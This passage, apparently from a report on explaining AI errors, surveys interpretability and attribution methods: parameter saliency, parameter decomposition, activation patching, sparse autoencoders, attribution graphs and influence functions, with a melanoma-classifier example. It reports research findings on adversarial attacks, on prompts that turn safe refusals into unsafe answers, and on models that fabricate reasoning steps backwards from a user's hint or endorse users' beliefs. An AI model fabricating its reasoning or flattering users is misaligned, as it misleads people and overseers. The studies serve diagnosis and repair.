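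Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, applied a slightly modified version of the score to adversarial images. They tested five attacks on four types of network, using only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack. Three of the attacks, including a standard many-step gradient attack, produced their highest scores in the late layers. DeepFool, which looks for a short route across the decision boundary, produced its highest scores in the early layers. The fifth attack affected almost all layers.

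These results are averages over thousands of images, and Souri and colleagues did not switch off or repair any filters. The results therefore show where gradients are unusual after an attack, but not that the filters there caused the errors. *Masking Adversarial Damage* (2022) measured how strongly parameters affect the loss on adversarial examples, and found the highest values in a different place, the first layers of a network called VGG-16. The two scores are calculated differently, so the apparent location of the weakness may depend on the choice of score as well as on the attack.

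Souri and colleagues also trained a network to estimate the perturbation in an altered image and subtract it, an approach that may be more useful to an investigator who lacks the original photograph. After this treatment, a ResNet-50 correctly classified 90.9% of CIFAR-10 images from the many-step attack, up from 2.1%. A second network used the estimated perturbation to identify which attack, if any, had produced an image, and was right 94.2% of the time. Both networks were tested on the kinds of attack they were trained on, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

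### What a large gradient means

Levin and colleagues conclude that the salient filters "are indeed responsible for misclassification" because changing them changed the network's answer, changing other filters had much less effect, and the repair carried over to similar mistakes. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they intervened in the network.

However, a gradient shows where a change would help, which may not be where the error arose. Opening a window cools an overheated room even if the boiler is at fault. In the linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, which mistook an altered three for a seven, the gradient of a standard loss for each weight is its input value multiplied by a factor that is the same for all the weights. But the attack shifted the score through each weight by ε times the size of that weight, so the weights with the largest gradients need not be the ones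 through which the attack shifted the score most.

Suppose one weight is 0.01 and its pixel has the value 1, while a second weight is 0.3 and its pixel has the value 0.05. The first weight has a gradient 20 times as large, but the attack shifted the score 30 times as much through the second. Comparing each gradient with its usual value does not solve this, because the size of an individual weight hardly affects its gradient or the gradient's usual value.

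The common factor causes another problem. It equals the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong answer, which is about 40% for the original three (score −0.4) and about 65% for the altered one (score 0.6). This increase alone makes all 1,000 gradients about 60% larger, ignoring the tiny changes in the inputs. Levin and colleagues found that misclassified images have higher saliencies on average and took this as support for the idea that salient filters are malfunctioning, but some increase would occur even if no filter were more at fault than any other.

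In their appendix, they switched off salient filters on images that the network had classified correctly, and the network's confidence in the right answer fell. Salient filters therefore seem to be influential for a particular image whether the answer is right or wrong, which is a further reason for caution.

Some later methods add a second measure to the gradient. *FairFLRep* (2025), which repairs unfair classifiers, treats the gradient as a weight's "responsibility" for an error but also measures how strongly the weight influences the output. The second measure would show that a weight of zero contributes nothing to the score, even though its gradient can be large. The two measures together still would not separate the effect of the perturbation from that of the rest of the image.

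In *Understanding Parameter Saliency via Extreme Value Theory*, Wang and Sato (2023) repeated the tests and found that the score favours late layers. The last group of layers in ResNet-50 contains about 41% of the filters but accounted for 73.6% of the 25 most salient. They attribute this to the division by σₖ, which lowers scores more in early layers because gradients vary more there. Their alternative score estimates how rarely a filter's gradient reaches the observed size, without assuming that the values follow a bell curve. With this score, only 50.8% of the top filters came from the last group, and it did about as well as the original in the ablation and fine-tuning tests on ImageNet.

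A much cruder rule, fine-tuning only the filters with large gradients in the last group, did 5 to 10% better than either ranking. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that the ranking identified the source of an error, since a rule that is barely designed to locate the source repairs more errors.

Wang and Sato also built a case where the fault should lie partly in the early layers. They trained a network on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers, which look so different that the network lacks suitable features. Fine-tuning only the last group now changed almost nothing. Yet 96.0% of the top 20 filters under the original score still came from that group, and adjusting those filters lowered confidence in the wrong class by only 2%, compared with up to 6% for filters chosen with the alternative score. An engineer relying on the original score might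 conclude that the last layers were at fault, when the network had never learned to recognise the relevant shapes.

### Repairing selected parameters

More recent work on locating faulty parameters has aimed mainly at repair. One method in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) looks for weights that affected the model's outputs on the inputs it got wrong but not on those it got right, and adjusts only those weights.

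In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of repair on adversarial errors. They ranked neurons and filters by approximate Shapley values to find those whose contribution differed most between faulty and normal behaviour. A Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is a contributor's share of a result, based on what it adds, on average, to every possible combination of the others. A search procedure then tried many small changes to the selected units' parameters and kept the ones that removed errors without lowering ordinary accuracy.

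Before the repair, a one-step attack fooled a CIFAR-10 network 80% of the time. The repair cut this rate by 95.0%, to about 4%, and lowered accuracy by 0.66%. For a network that recognises traffic signs, the repair cut the rate by 99.8% from 70%. The size of the reduction depended heavily on which units were adjusted. On the CIFAR-10 network, the same search reduced the success rate by only 0.48% when it adjusted random units and by 0.66% when it adjusted the lowest-ranked ones.

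This is better evidence for the ranking than Levin and colleagues had, but the test of the repair is weak. Sun and colleagues made the adversarial images using the unrepaired network, then used one set for the repair and another for the test. A real attacker could compute new perturbations against the repaired network. If the mole classifier's manufacturer reported such a repair to a regulator, the regulator would need to see the results of a fresh attack.

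A fault is much easier to locate when it has a definite place. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) planted faults in vision models, for example by flipping the weights inside some filters or changing the order in which a model receives colours. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, could read the weights and run the model a limited number of times. It repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and left all 21 healthy ones alone. The agent repaired the model in 115 of the 124 runs where its diagnosis was correct, and in none of the 13 where its diagnosis was wrong.

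A model damaged by flipped weights can be restored exactly by flipping them back, and its original behaviour is the standard for judging the repair. A classifier that is vulnerable to adversarial examples usually has no earlier version without the vulnerability, because the training that made it accurate also made it vulnerable. The agent also did worse without a reliable record of what the activations should look like, and missed faults that lowered accuracy by only one to three points.

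Faults that a network has learned are harder to remove, even when someone knows how they arose. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), an AI model called Astra had to repair a 12-breed classifier that had been trained further on mislabeled photographs. This training had changed only the last two layers, and Astra received the damaged weights and a full description of the fault. Its typical correction removed a uniform shift in each row of weights. That shift made up most of the damage early on, but less of it later, after the damage had spread into the hidden units. Of 31 failed repairs, 22 removed only part of the damage.

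### Splitting the parameters into mechanisms

Designers decide how a network's weights are divided into filters and layers, but the mechanisms learned in training need not follow those divisions. A mechanism may use parts of many filters and share those filters with other mechanisms. Parameter decomposition tries to find the mechanisms themselves. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

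*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a version in which the parts add up to the original parameters and each input needs only a few of them. Every part was as large as the whole network, which took a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the cost by splitting each table of weights, W, into much simpler pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Piece c adds the direction u_c to the output, scaled by v_c · h, which measures how strongly the incoming activations h point in the direction v_c. There can be more pieces than W has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

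Many sets of pieces add up to W, and most of them have nothing to do with how the network works. The method therefore also requires that the network need as few pieces as possible for each input, that each piece be simple, and that the output stay the same when any combination of the unneeded pieces is switched off. The last condition rules out sets that contain a separate piece for every training example, each of which just reproduces the right output. Such a set could pass a test that switched off all the unneeded pieces together, but it would fail when some of them stayed on and interfered.

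*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) enforces this condition more strictly. During training, its method searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal does the most damage, and penalises the decomposition for that damage. The method is called "adversarial" because of this search, not because it involves altered inputs.

The researchers applied the method to a small language model with 67 million parameters. The model used about 10,000 pieces in total and needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. As a demonstration, they changed one piece by hand, which altered the model's predictions of emoticons. An edit like this tests an explanation, because the researchers have to predict what the change will do before they make it.

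The decomposition is still rough. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces marked as needed, the model performed about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. Removing only pieces marked as unneeded also changed the output, moderately when a 20-step search chose a damaging combination and drastically when the search ran for 320 steps.

None of this work has explained an adversarial error. Bushnaq and colleagues list vision models among the subjects for future research. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a newer variant that could reduce the computation such a study needs, because it recovers only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data. For the mole classifier, an investigator could choose altered and unaltered photographs of melanomas and look for pieces that the network needs only for the altered ones.

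The method may be least reliable on adversarial inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the pieces they leave out are still slightly involved in the computation. They argue that this matters only in extremely rare cases, but attackers search for such cases. If the perturbation works by adding up thousands of small contributions, as the superposition theory suggests, a short list of needed pieces would leave out much of the cause, and a complete list could be too long for a court or an engineer to use.

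## Can an error be traced through neurons, features and circuits?

A perturbation affects the label only through the classifier's activations. An investigator who has both the original melanoma photograph and the altered one can therefore run the classifier on each and see where the activations differ. To explain this particular error, the investigator must also show which differences caused the wrong label and say what those activations represent.

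### Neurons that seemed to detect birds

Researchers often call a unit of a network a neuron, and they usually work out what it represents by looking at the inputs that activate it most. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes work from 2014 that found neurons that detect edges in AlexNet's early layers and neurons that respond to more complex patterns in its deeper layers. If the pictures that most activated a neuron all showed birds' heads, people called it a bird-head detector.

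Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, checked such names on adversarial images. They made ten altered versions of each of 50,000 ImageNet test pictures, each aimed at a different unlikely class and designed to fool AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 at once. For each neuron, they looked at the 1% of ordinary pictures and the 1% of altered pictures that activated it most.

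One neuron in VGG-16 responded to birds' heads in ordinary pictures. In pictures altered by an attacker, it responded to many kinds of objects, most of which the network had misclassified as birds, but not to real birds. In general, the more specific a neuron's apparent meaning, the more its activation followed the class the attacker had chosen instead of what the picture showed.

Dong and colleagues concluded that these neurons detect only patches that help to tell the classes apart, not objects. A name based on ordinary pictures may therefore not describe what a neuron responds to in the altered picture under investigation. If the "bird head" neuron responds to an altered picture of a bus, the error has already arisen by that layer, but the picture need not contain anything that looks like a bird.

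They tried to make the names reliable by changing the training. Their loss for a picture x and its adversarial version x′ has three parts:

L = α ℓ(x) + (1 − α) ℓ(x′) + β ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖²

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss, φ is the list of activations in the last convolutional layer, and α and β set the weight of each part. Ordinary adversarial training rewards only the right answer on the altered picture. The last term also penalises the network for producing different activations on the two pictures.

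After this training, the ordinary and altered pictures that most activated a neuron showed similar things. Dong and colleagues could then trace a decision by removing one neuron's activation at a time and recording how much the output changed. In one example, VGG-16 labelled an altered picture of a bulbul (a songbird) as "moving van", but the influential neurons included one that responded to birds. A person who notices this contradiction can suspect an attack. They still have to work out which class each influential neuron supports, because removing a neuron that supports either the true class or the wrong one can change the output a lot.

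The training lowered VGG-16's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 68.2% to 62.8%, and ResNet-18's from 66.4% to 64.2%. The retrained ResNet-18 classified 46.4% of the altered pictures correctly, up from almost none, but Dong and colleagues had made those pictures to fool the original networks. A new one-step attack that changed colour values by up to 5 on a scale of 255 cut the retrained network's accuracy to 3.6%. Such an attack might make the neurons' names unreliable again.

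### Replacing activations from one run with those from another

Removing a neuron shows that it matters to the answer, but not that the perturbation acted through it. Activation patching tests this more directly. The investigator runs the classifier on the original photograph and on the altered one, saving the activations each time. The investigator then runs it on the altered photograph again, but replaces selected activations with those saved from the original and lets the later layers continue from there. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes such experiments as the last step of a cycle in which researchers divide a network into components, propose a role for each, and test the proposal.

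Let z be the score for "melanoma" minus the score for "harmless". The share of the damage that a patch undoes is:

restored fraction = (z_patched − z_altered) / (z_original − z_altered)

A fraction of 0 means the patch made no difference, and 1 means it restored the original scores. The simple mole classifier gives border irregularity a weight of 1 and a faint texture a weight of 200. Suppose one of its layers stores the two measurements as separate activations, and the attacker lowers both by 0.03.

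| Run | Border | Texture | z | Restored fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 1.00 | 0.02 | 5.00 | – |
| Altered photograph | 0.97 | −0.01 | −1.03 | – |
| Altered, with border patched | 1.00 | −0.01 | −1.00 | 0.5% |
| Altered, with texture patched | 0.97 | 0.02 | 4.97 | 99.5% |

Both activations changed by the same amount, so comparing the first two runs would not show which one mattered. Patching shows that nearly all the damage came through the texture activation.

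The fraction of the difference that a patch restores is more informative than whether the label changes. Here any patch that restores more than about 17% makes z positive and changes the label back to "melanoma", so an expert who reported only that a patch had corrected the error could be describing a minor contributor. Patching too much is also uninformative. In a network where each layer feeds only the next, replacing all the activations of any one layer restores 100%, because everything after that layer then runs as it did for the original photograph.

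The two fractions in the table add up to 100% because this classifier is linear, but such fractions often don't in a deep network. If the texture activation passes through another unit in the next layer, patching either one may restore 99.5%, even though both are part of the same chain of events. If two units can each keep the score low, the investigator may have to patch both to restore any of it.

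An investigator can also patch in the opposite direction, copying activations from the altered run into the original one to test whether they are enough to cause the error. Both directions require the original photograph.

### Repairing a network with typical activations

An investigator who lacks the original photograph can replace an activation with a value typical of ordinary inputs. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of replacement to repair networks. The system records each run of a network as a graph whose nodes are the active neurons and whose edges are the weights between them. The idea comes from computer security, where analysts reconstruct a break-in from a graph of the programs, files and network connections involved.

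DeepProv compares the graphs of many ordinary and adversarial inputs. It measures how often and how strongly each neuron is active, and it trains a second network to tell the two kinds of graph apart. These networks were right 99% of the time, and an attribution method identified the neurons and connections they relied on. For a digit classifier under a one-step attack, about 98% of the influential neurons were influential only on adversarial inputs.

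The repair does not change any weights. DeepProv switches off neurons that are active only under attack, and moves the activation a of other selected neurons towards a reference value r taken from ordinary inputs:

new activation = a − α(a − r)

Ben Hmida and colleagues got the best results with α = 1, which completely replaces a with r. The table shows some of their results when the same type of attack guided the repair and tested it.

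| Network | Attack | Accuracy under attack, before and after repair | Accuracy on unaltered inputs, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Many-step gradient attack | 3.5%, 74.6% | 97.7%, 97.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 photographs | Many-step gradient attack | 3.1%, 63.3% | 87.9%, 84.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 photographs | Stronger, self-adjusting version | 4.1%, 26.3% | 87.9%, 85.5% |
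| Malware detector | Features added to disguise malware | 0.05%, 84.3% | 94.9%, 94.6% |

For ResNet-18, they added a detector and applied the repair only to inputs the detector flagged as adversarial. Repairs also worked against some other attacks, but not all. A repair based on a one-step attack raised the digit classifier's accuracy under the many-step attack to 73.8%, while one based on Square, an attack that does not use the network's gradients, left it at 5.9%. As with the repairs that Sun and colleagues tested, a regulator would want to know how well the network and its detector withstand an attacker who has studied both.

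Changing a single layer produced about 85% of the total improvement on average, and early layers usually mattered most. This suggests where engineers should intervene, but it only weakly explains any one error. The reference values come from ordinary inputs of every class, so they do not show what the activations would have been for this patient's mole. The method requires little human interpretation beyond setting the threshold at which a neuron counts as influential. However, the neurons are unlabelled, so a court would learn only that certain numbered neurons behaved unusually.

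### Features in place of neurons

Naming neurons is hard partly because of superposition, since one neuron can take part in many features. Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton and Lewis used to look for superposition, try to separate these features. For a list of activations h, a common version computes a strength for each feature i in a large dictionary and then rebuilds h from the features' directions:

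fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the lists eᵢ, dᵢ and c and the numbers bᵢ to make ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …) as small as possible. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalises active features, so only a few of the thousands or millions in the dictionary are active on any input. An investigator can patch or remove these features, as with neurons. OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find what it calls a "misaligned persona" feature in its model GPT-4o.

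The reconstruction error, h − ĥ, remains unexplained. People also name features, like neurons, by looking at the inputs that activate them most. Dong and colleagues' warning therefore applies here too, because a name that fits ordinary inputs may not fit an input designed to mislead the model.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model but does not show how they produce the next ones. *Circuit Tracing*, from the AI company Anthropic, addresses this by building a replacement model, in which a "cross-layer transcoder" takes the place of some of a language model's layers. The transcoder is a network of more readable features trained to imitate what those layers compute. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph for one prompt, with the active features as nodes and their effects on one another as edges. They remove the minor nodes and group related ones by hand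 to get a simplified picture of a circuit, a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using a transcoder with 30 million features. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test the graph, they replaced the Texas features with California features in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento".

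### A model that worked backwards from a wrong hint

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a case in which a user misled the model. The user asked for a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423 and said they had worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model cannot compute such a cosine directly, but it wrote out the steps as if it had. It gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. The true cosine, in radians, is about 0.76.

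The attribution graph shows that the model got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's suggested answer, 4, to an intermediate step that would fit. Features for 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 activated features for dividing 4 by 5, and these made the model more likely to write an 8. The written steps describe a calculation that did not happen, so they would have misled anyone who used them to explain the error.

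Suppressing each group of features in the original model moved the answer away from 0.8, as the graph predicted. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the hint, the model's reasoning led to the new number. When they asked about the square root of 0.64 instead, the model always worked out that the square root of 64 is 8, whatever the hint. In the cosine case, the hint worked much like an adversarial perturbation.

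The trace shows how the hint led to the wrong step but not why the model used the hint. That depends on attention, the part of the model that moves information from one word to another, and the method copies the attention pattern from the original run without explaining it. Lindsey and colleagues also had a clear idea of what they would find, so the case is easier than an investigation that starts with only a wrong answer.

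The method can also explain errors that nobody provoked. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper by other people. In this model, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. Karpathy's name activated some of the familiarity features although the model did not have a correct answer. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly suppressed those features, the model declined to answer. Engineers could act on this specific fault, in which recognizing a name leads the model to respond as if it knew the answer.

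### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even for these, their explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model computed. In the experiments on unfamiliar names, they often had to change features by much more than the features' normal activation to get an effect, which suggests that other mechanisms were involved.

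It is also hard to tell from the graphs why something did not happen. In one case the model began a harmful answer and refused only after the first sentence. The graph showed which features had produced the opening words but not why the features for refusal had failed to activate sooner. Similarly, if the classifier that missed the melanoma has features for melanoma, the patient wants to know why they stayed inactive. An investigator who has the original photograph is better placed to find out, because those features were presumably active when the classifier processed it. Patching earlier activations from that run into the failed one can show which inputs the features were missing.

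Lindsey and colleagues report that an experienced reader can often spot the key mechanism in a graph in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, though checks take additional time. Anthropic says it takes a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words, while the reasoning of current models can run to thousands of words.

This work also requires judgement. People name the features, decide which belong together, and choose what to leave out of the final diagram, and Lindsey and colleagues describe the resulting simplifications as subjective. To limit bias, they fixed the names and groups before measuring the effects of their interventions. Some graphs were still ambiguous. When the model suggested asking a man with fatigue and swollen ankles about chest pain, the graph contained features for heart failure and for a blocked coronary artery, but it did not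 show whether the model had compared the two diagnoses.

### Finding the features behind a bad habit

A company whose model keeps giving a certain kind of bad answer cannot study every answer for hours, and a separate run for each of millions of features would be too expensive. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a shortcut that OpenAI has used. It estimates the effect of every feature from a single gradient calculation:

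δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the list of activations at one position in the prompt, ā is its average over many prompts, d is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient of the loss on the model's answer with respect to a. The last bracket measures how much more of the feature is present than usual. If g · d is −0.5 and the feature is 3 above its average, then δ is 1.5. Returning the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 1.5, making the answer about 4.5 times less likely.

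δ is a better guide to what produced the answer than parameter saliency, which uses the gradient alone, because δ is large only if the feature was also unusually active. It is still an approximation, and a poor one if the gradient changes much between a and ā. For an adversarial image, an investigator could replace ā with the activations from the original photograph, and δ would then estimate the effect of patching each feature.

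Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two faulty models. One had begun to give harmful answers on other subjects too after further training on inaccurate health information. The other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. They collected pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts, 35 from one model and 148 from the other, and looked for the features whose δ differed most between the good and bad answers.

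They tested the top 100 features by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. GPT-5 graded the resulting answers. More of these features changed the behaviour than of the 100 features whose activations differed most between the faulty model and a healthy one. Similarly, in the mole example, the border and the texture changed equally but only the texture mattered.

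The same feature ranked first for both models. It is most active on heated political argument, and words associated with it include "outrage" and "screaming", so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. Steering with it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%.

This gives engineers a good lead, but the scores are averages over many answers, so it explains a general tendency of the model. Steering shows that the feature can produce such answers. To find out how much the feature contributed to one harmful answer, an investigator would have to remove it from that run and measure the change. The method needs less human labour than an attribution graph because GPT-5 graded the answers and described the texts that activate the feature, but part of the explanation therefore depends on another model's judgement.

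### Seven states for describing a failure

In *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail*, Ding, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same terms could describe both ordinary reasoning errors and errors that an attacker provokes. Their framework, CauTrace, scores a language model's activations for seven "functional states" at each step of an answer. They illustrate the states with the question of whether a person born in 2000 could legally vote in the United States in 2017.

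| State | What it involves | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Premise binding | Connecting the facts in the question | Born in 2000, voting in 2017, in the United States |
| Knowledge retrieval | Recalling relevant facts | Voters must be at least 18 |
| Reasoning composition | Combining the facts | The age rule applies to this person |
| Operational computation | Calculating | The person is 17 |
| Formal rule tracking | Keeping to the rules of the task | The answer must be yes or no |
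| Answer commitment | Settling on an answer | No |
| Self-verification | Checking the answer | The age and the rule both support "no" |

Ding and colleagues call the first five "support" states. They read each state's score with a probe, a simple linear classifier trained on the activations. The training labels came from rules based on the type of task, the position in the text and the label of the final output, not from people marking the model's state at each step. The probes reproduced these labels almost perfectly, but that shows only that they learned the rules. Because the rules took account of the output, some of the differences between correct and failed answers may come from the labeling rules themselves.

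Two signs of ordinary failure appeared in most models. One is a lower ratio of self-verification to answer commitment, which suggests the model settled on an answer without much checking. The other is a difference in agreement between the two updates each layer makes to the activations, one by attention and one by a block of ordinary units. Agreement is +1 if both updates move a state's score in the same direction and −1 if they move it in opposite directions. The table gives the average agreement for failed answers minus the average for correct ones.

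| Model | Agreement on support states | Ratio of verification to commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.200 | −7.783 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.450 | −5.292 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.057 | −1.192 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.040 | −1.752 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | −0.052 | −13.085 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | −0.022 | −13.558 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | −0.042 | −15.519 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | −0.012 | −1.102 |

The ratio fell in all eight models and agreement fell in seven, though often only slightly. The size of the drop in the ratio varied so much that a threshold set for a LLaMA model would be useless for a Qwen one. Other measures rose in some models and fell in others, including how closely the main direction in the attention activations matched the one for answer commitment. In failed answers, verification came significantly later relative to commitment in the 3B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, but not in the other two.

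Ding and colleagues then added misleading material to prompts without changing the correct answer. In 500 pairs of reasoning prompts per model, this turned a good answer into a bad one in 1.8% to 6.2% of pairs. In 300 pairs of prompts that the model should have refused, it turned a safe refusal into an unsafe or partly unsafe answer in 12.7% to 22.3%. The internal changes were larger when the answer got worse. The strongest changes involved computation and rule tracking for reasoning prompts, and answer commitment for refusal prompts, where they were much weaker.

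On this evidence, ordinary and provoked failures disturb the same set of states but do not follow a common path. This conclusion is tentative for reasoning errors, because only nine of the 500 pairs (1.8%) produced failures, and Ding and colleagues report the strongest of many signals they measured.

CauTrace did little better than guessing at identifying which of the seven states an attack had targeted, a task that matters more to an investigator. Each misleading prompt targeted one state, and that state changed most in 15.2% to 16.6% of cases, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Ding and colleagues accept that the framework cannot identify an attack's target. An expert could use it to testify that a model had done little checking before it answered, but not to say which step the attacker had disrupted.

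The repairs reduced failures slightly. On 200 held-out pairs, Qwen2.5-1.5B failed on 76% of the misleading prompts. When CauTrace flagged an answer as risky and had the model rebuild its support, check the rules and verify the result, the failure rate fell to 71%. A generic request to review the answer lowered it to 72%, which was not a statistically significant difference from CauTrace's result. Repairs tailored to the diagnosed type of failure gave a rate of 73%, and repairs for a deliberately wrong type gave 73.5%, so diagnosing the type added almost nothing.

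Steering did no better. Ding and colleagues took 12 pairs in which a misleading prompt had made Qwen2.5-7B give an unsafe answer, and pushed the activations towards support, rule tracking and verification and away from commitment. This prevented four of the 12 failures, but so did pushing in a random direction, in the reverse direction, or towards the wrong states. Only the intended direction improved the scores for risk, rule tracking and verification together. Ding and colleagues count this in favour of their account, but it is weak support. They built the direction from the same states that the probes measure, so adding it should improve those scores whether or not the model reasons better.

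## Can an error be traced back to the training that produced it?

People chose the mole classifier's photographs, labels and stages of training, but not its weights or features. If an investigator could show that certain photographs or a certain stage produced the error, the forum would know whose conduct to examine.

### Estimating the effect of one training example

The obvious way to test whether a photograph caused an error is to remove it from the training data, train the classifier again and see whether the error disappears. Testing each of 100,000 photographs this way would take 100,000 training runs. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) used influence functions to estimate, without retraining, the effect of removing a photograph. Statisticians first used these functions on small linear models.

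Suppose training has found the parameters that minimise the average loss over n examples. The gradient of the average loss is zero there. If one example z then gets a small extra weight ε, the minimum moves by a small amount Δ. At the new position, the gradient of the average loss is about HΔ, where H is the curvature of the loss (the Hessian), a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. The extra weight adds ε∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. The two must cancel at the new minimum:

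HΔ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the resulting Δ by the gradient of the loss on the misclassified input x gives the effect on the error:

change in the loss on x if z is removed ≈ (1/n) ∇L(x) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

If the result is negative, the loss would be lower without z, so z contributed to the error.

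For example, suppose a classifier has two parameters and was trained on 1,000 photographs. The gradient is (0.4, 0.2) for the misclassified melanoma and (0.5, −0.3) for one training photograph. The curvature is 2 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second, and the two do not interact. The estimated change in the melanoma's loss from removing the photograph is (0.4 × 0.5 / 2 − 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.1) / 1,000, or −0.0005, so the photograph made the error slightly worse. The second parameter contributes most to the estimate because its curvature is low, meaning the other photographs constrain it only weakly. The dot product of the two gradients alone is +0.14, so without the curvature the photograph would seem to have helped.

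Koh and Liang showed that calculating the influence of training records can uncover a cause that is not apparent from a model's parameters. They trained a simple model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving four, and the model then misclassified many children in the test data. The weight for being a child did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights. But when Koh and Liang calculated how much each training record influenced the prediction for one misclassified child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. A forum could then ask who had selected those four records.

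### Why the estimates fail in deep networks

The derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Deep networks have many minima, and developers usually stop training early. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) treats these as conceptual problems with the method, because the Hessian (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives) may have no inverse, and there may be no unique answer to how a change in the training data would change the model. The Hessian is also far too large to compute for a network with millions of parameters, so researchers approximate it.

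Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes in loss for an image network with only about 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when the estimates put the training examples in the same order as retraining does and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. For the handwritten digit with the highest loss, the rank correlation fell from 0.87 in a small network to 0.22 in ResNet-50. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it was 0.36 for the image with the highest loss and 0.09 for one with a typical loss. On ImageNet, it was below 0.15 for both images they tried.

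Retraining was also an unreliable standard. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet network a little longer without removing any images, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. They questioned whether removing one image out of 1.2 million could noticeably change a network.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argued in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that most of the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining arises because they measure different things, not because of calculation errors. Retraining starts from new random parameters, whereas an influence function in effect estimates what would happen if the finished model were adjusted slightly to fit one example less well, while its parameters and other predictions stayed close to their current values. The estimates matched the results of that adjustment well. This makes them useful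 for finding mislabelled photographs, but a court that asks what would have happened if the manufacturer had never used a photograph is asking about retraining.

### Following one training run

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes several ways researchers have tried to improve data attribution. Some methods approximate the curvature more accurately, some follow the parameters' path during training, and others retrain models on many random subsets of the training data to estimate how the outputs depend on which data was included.

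Two training runs on the same data normally produce different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. Earlier methods could therefore predict only how a newly trained model would behave on average. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the starting parameters and the order, so that the model's output depends only on how much weight each training example gets. The effect of changing those weights then has an exact answer. The method works backwards from the last training step to the first, calculates how a change in each example's weight would have affected the output through that step, and adds up the results. This suits a case explanation, which has to account for the particular classifier the clinic bought.

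For a small ResNet retrained without a random 1% of its CIFAR-10 training images, the predicted losses had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual ones, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For a language model with two billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. Studying one error takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, which a manufacturer could afford when investigating one missed melanoma. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to many errors at once.

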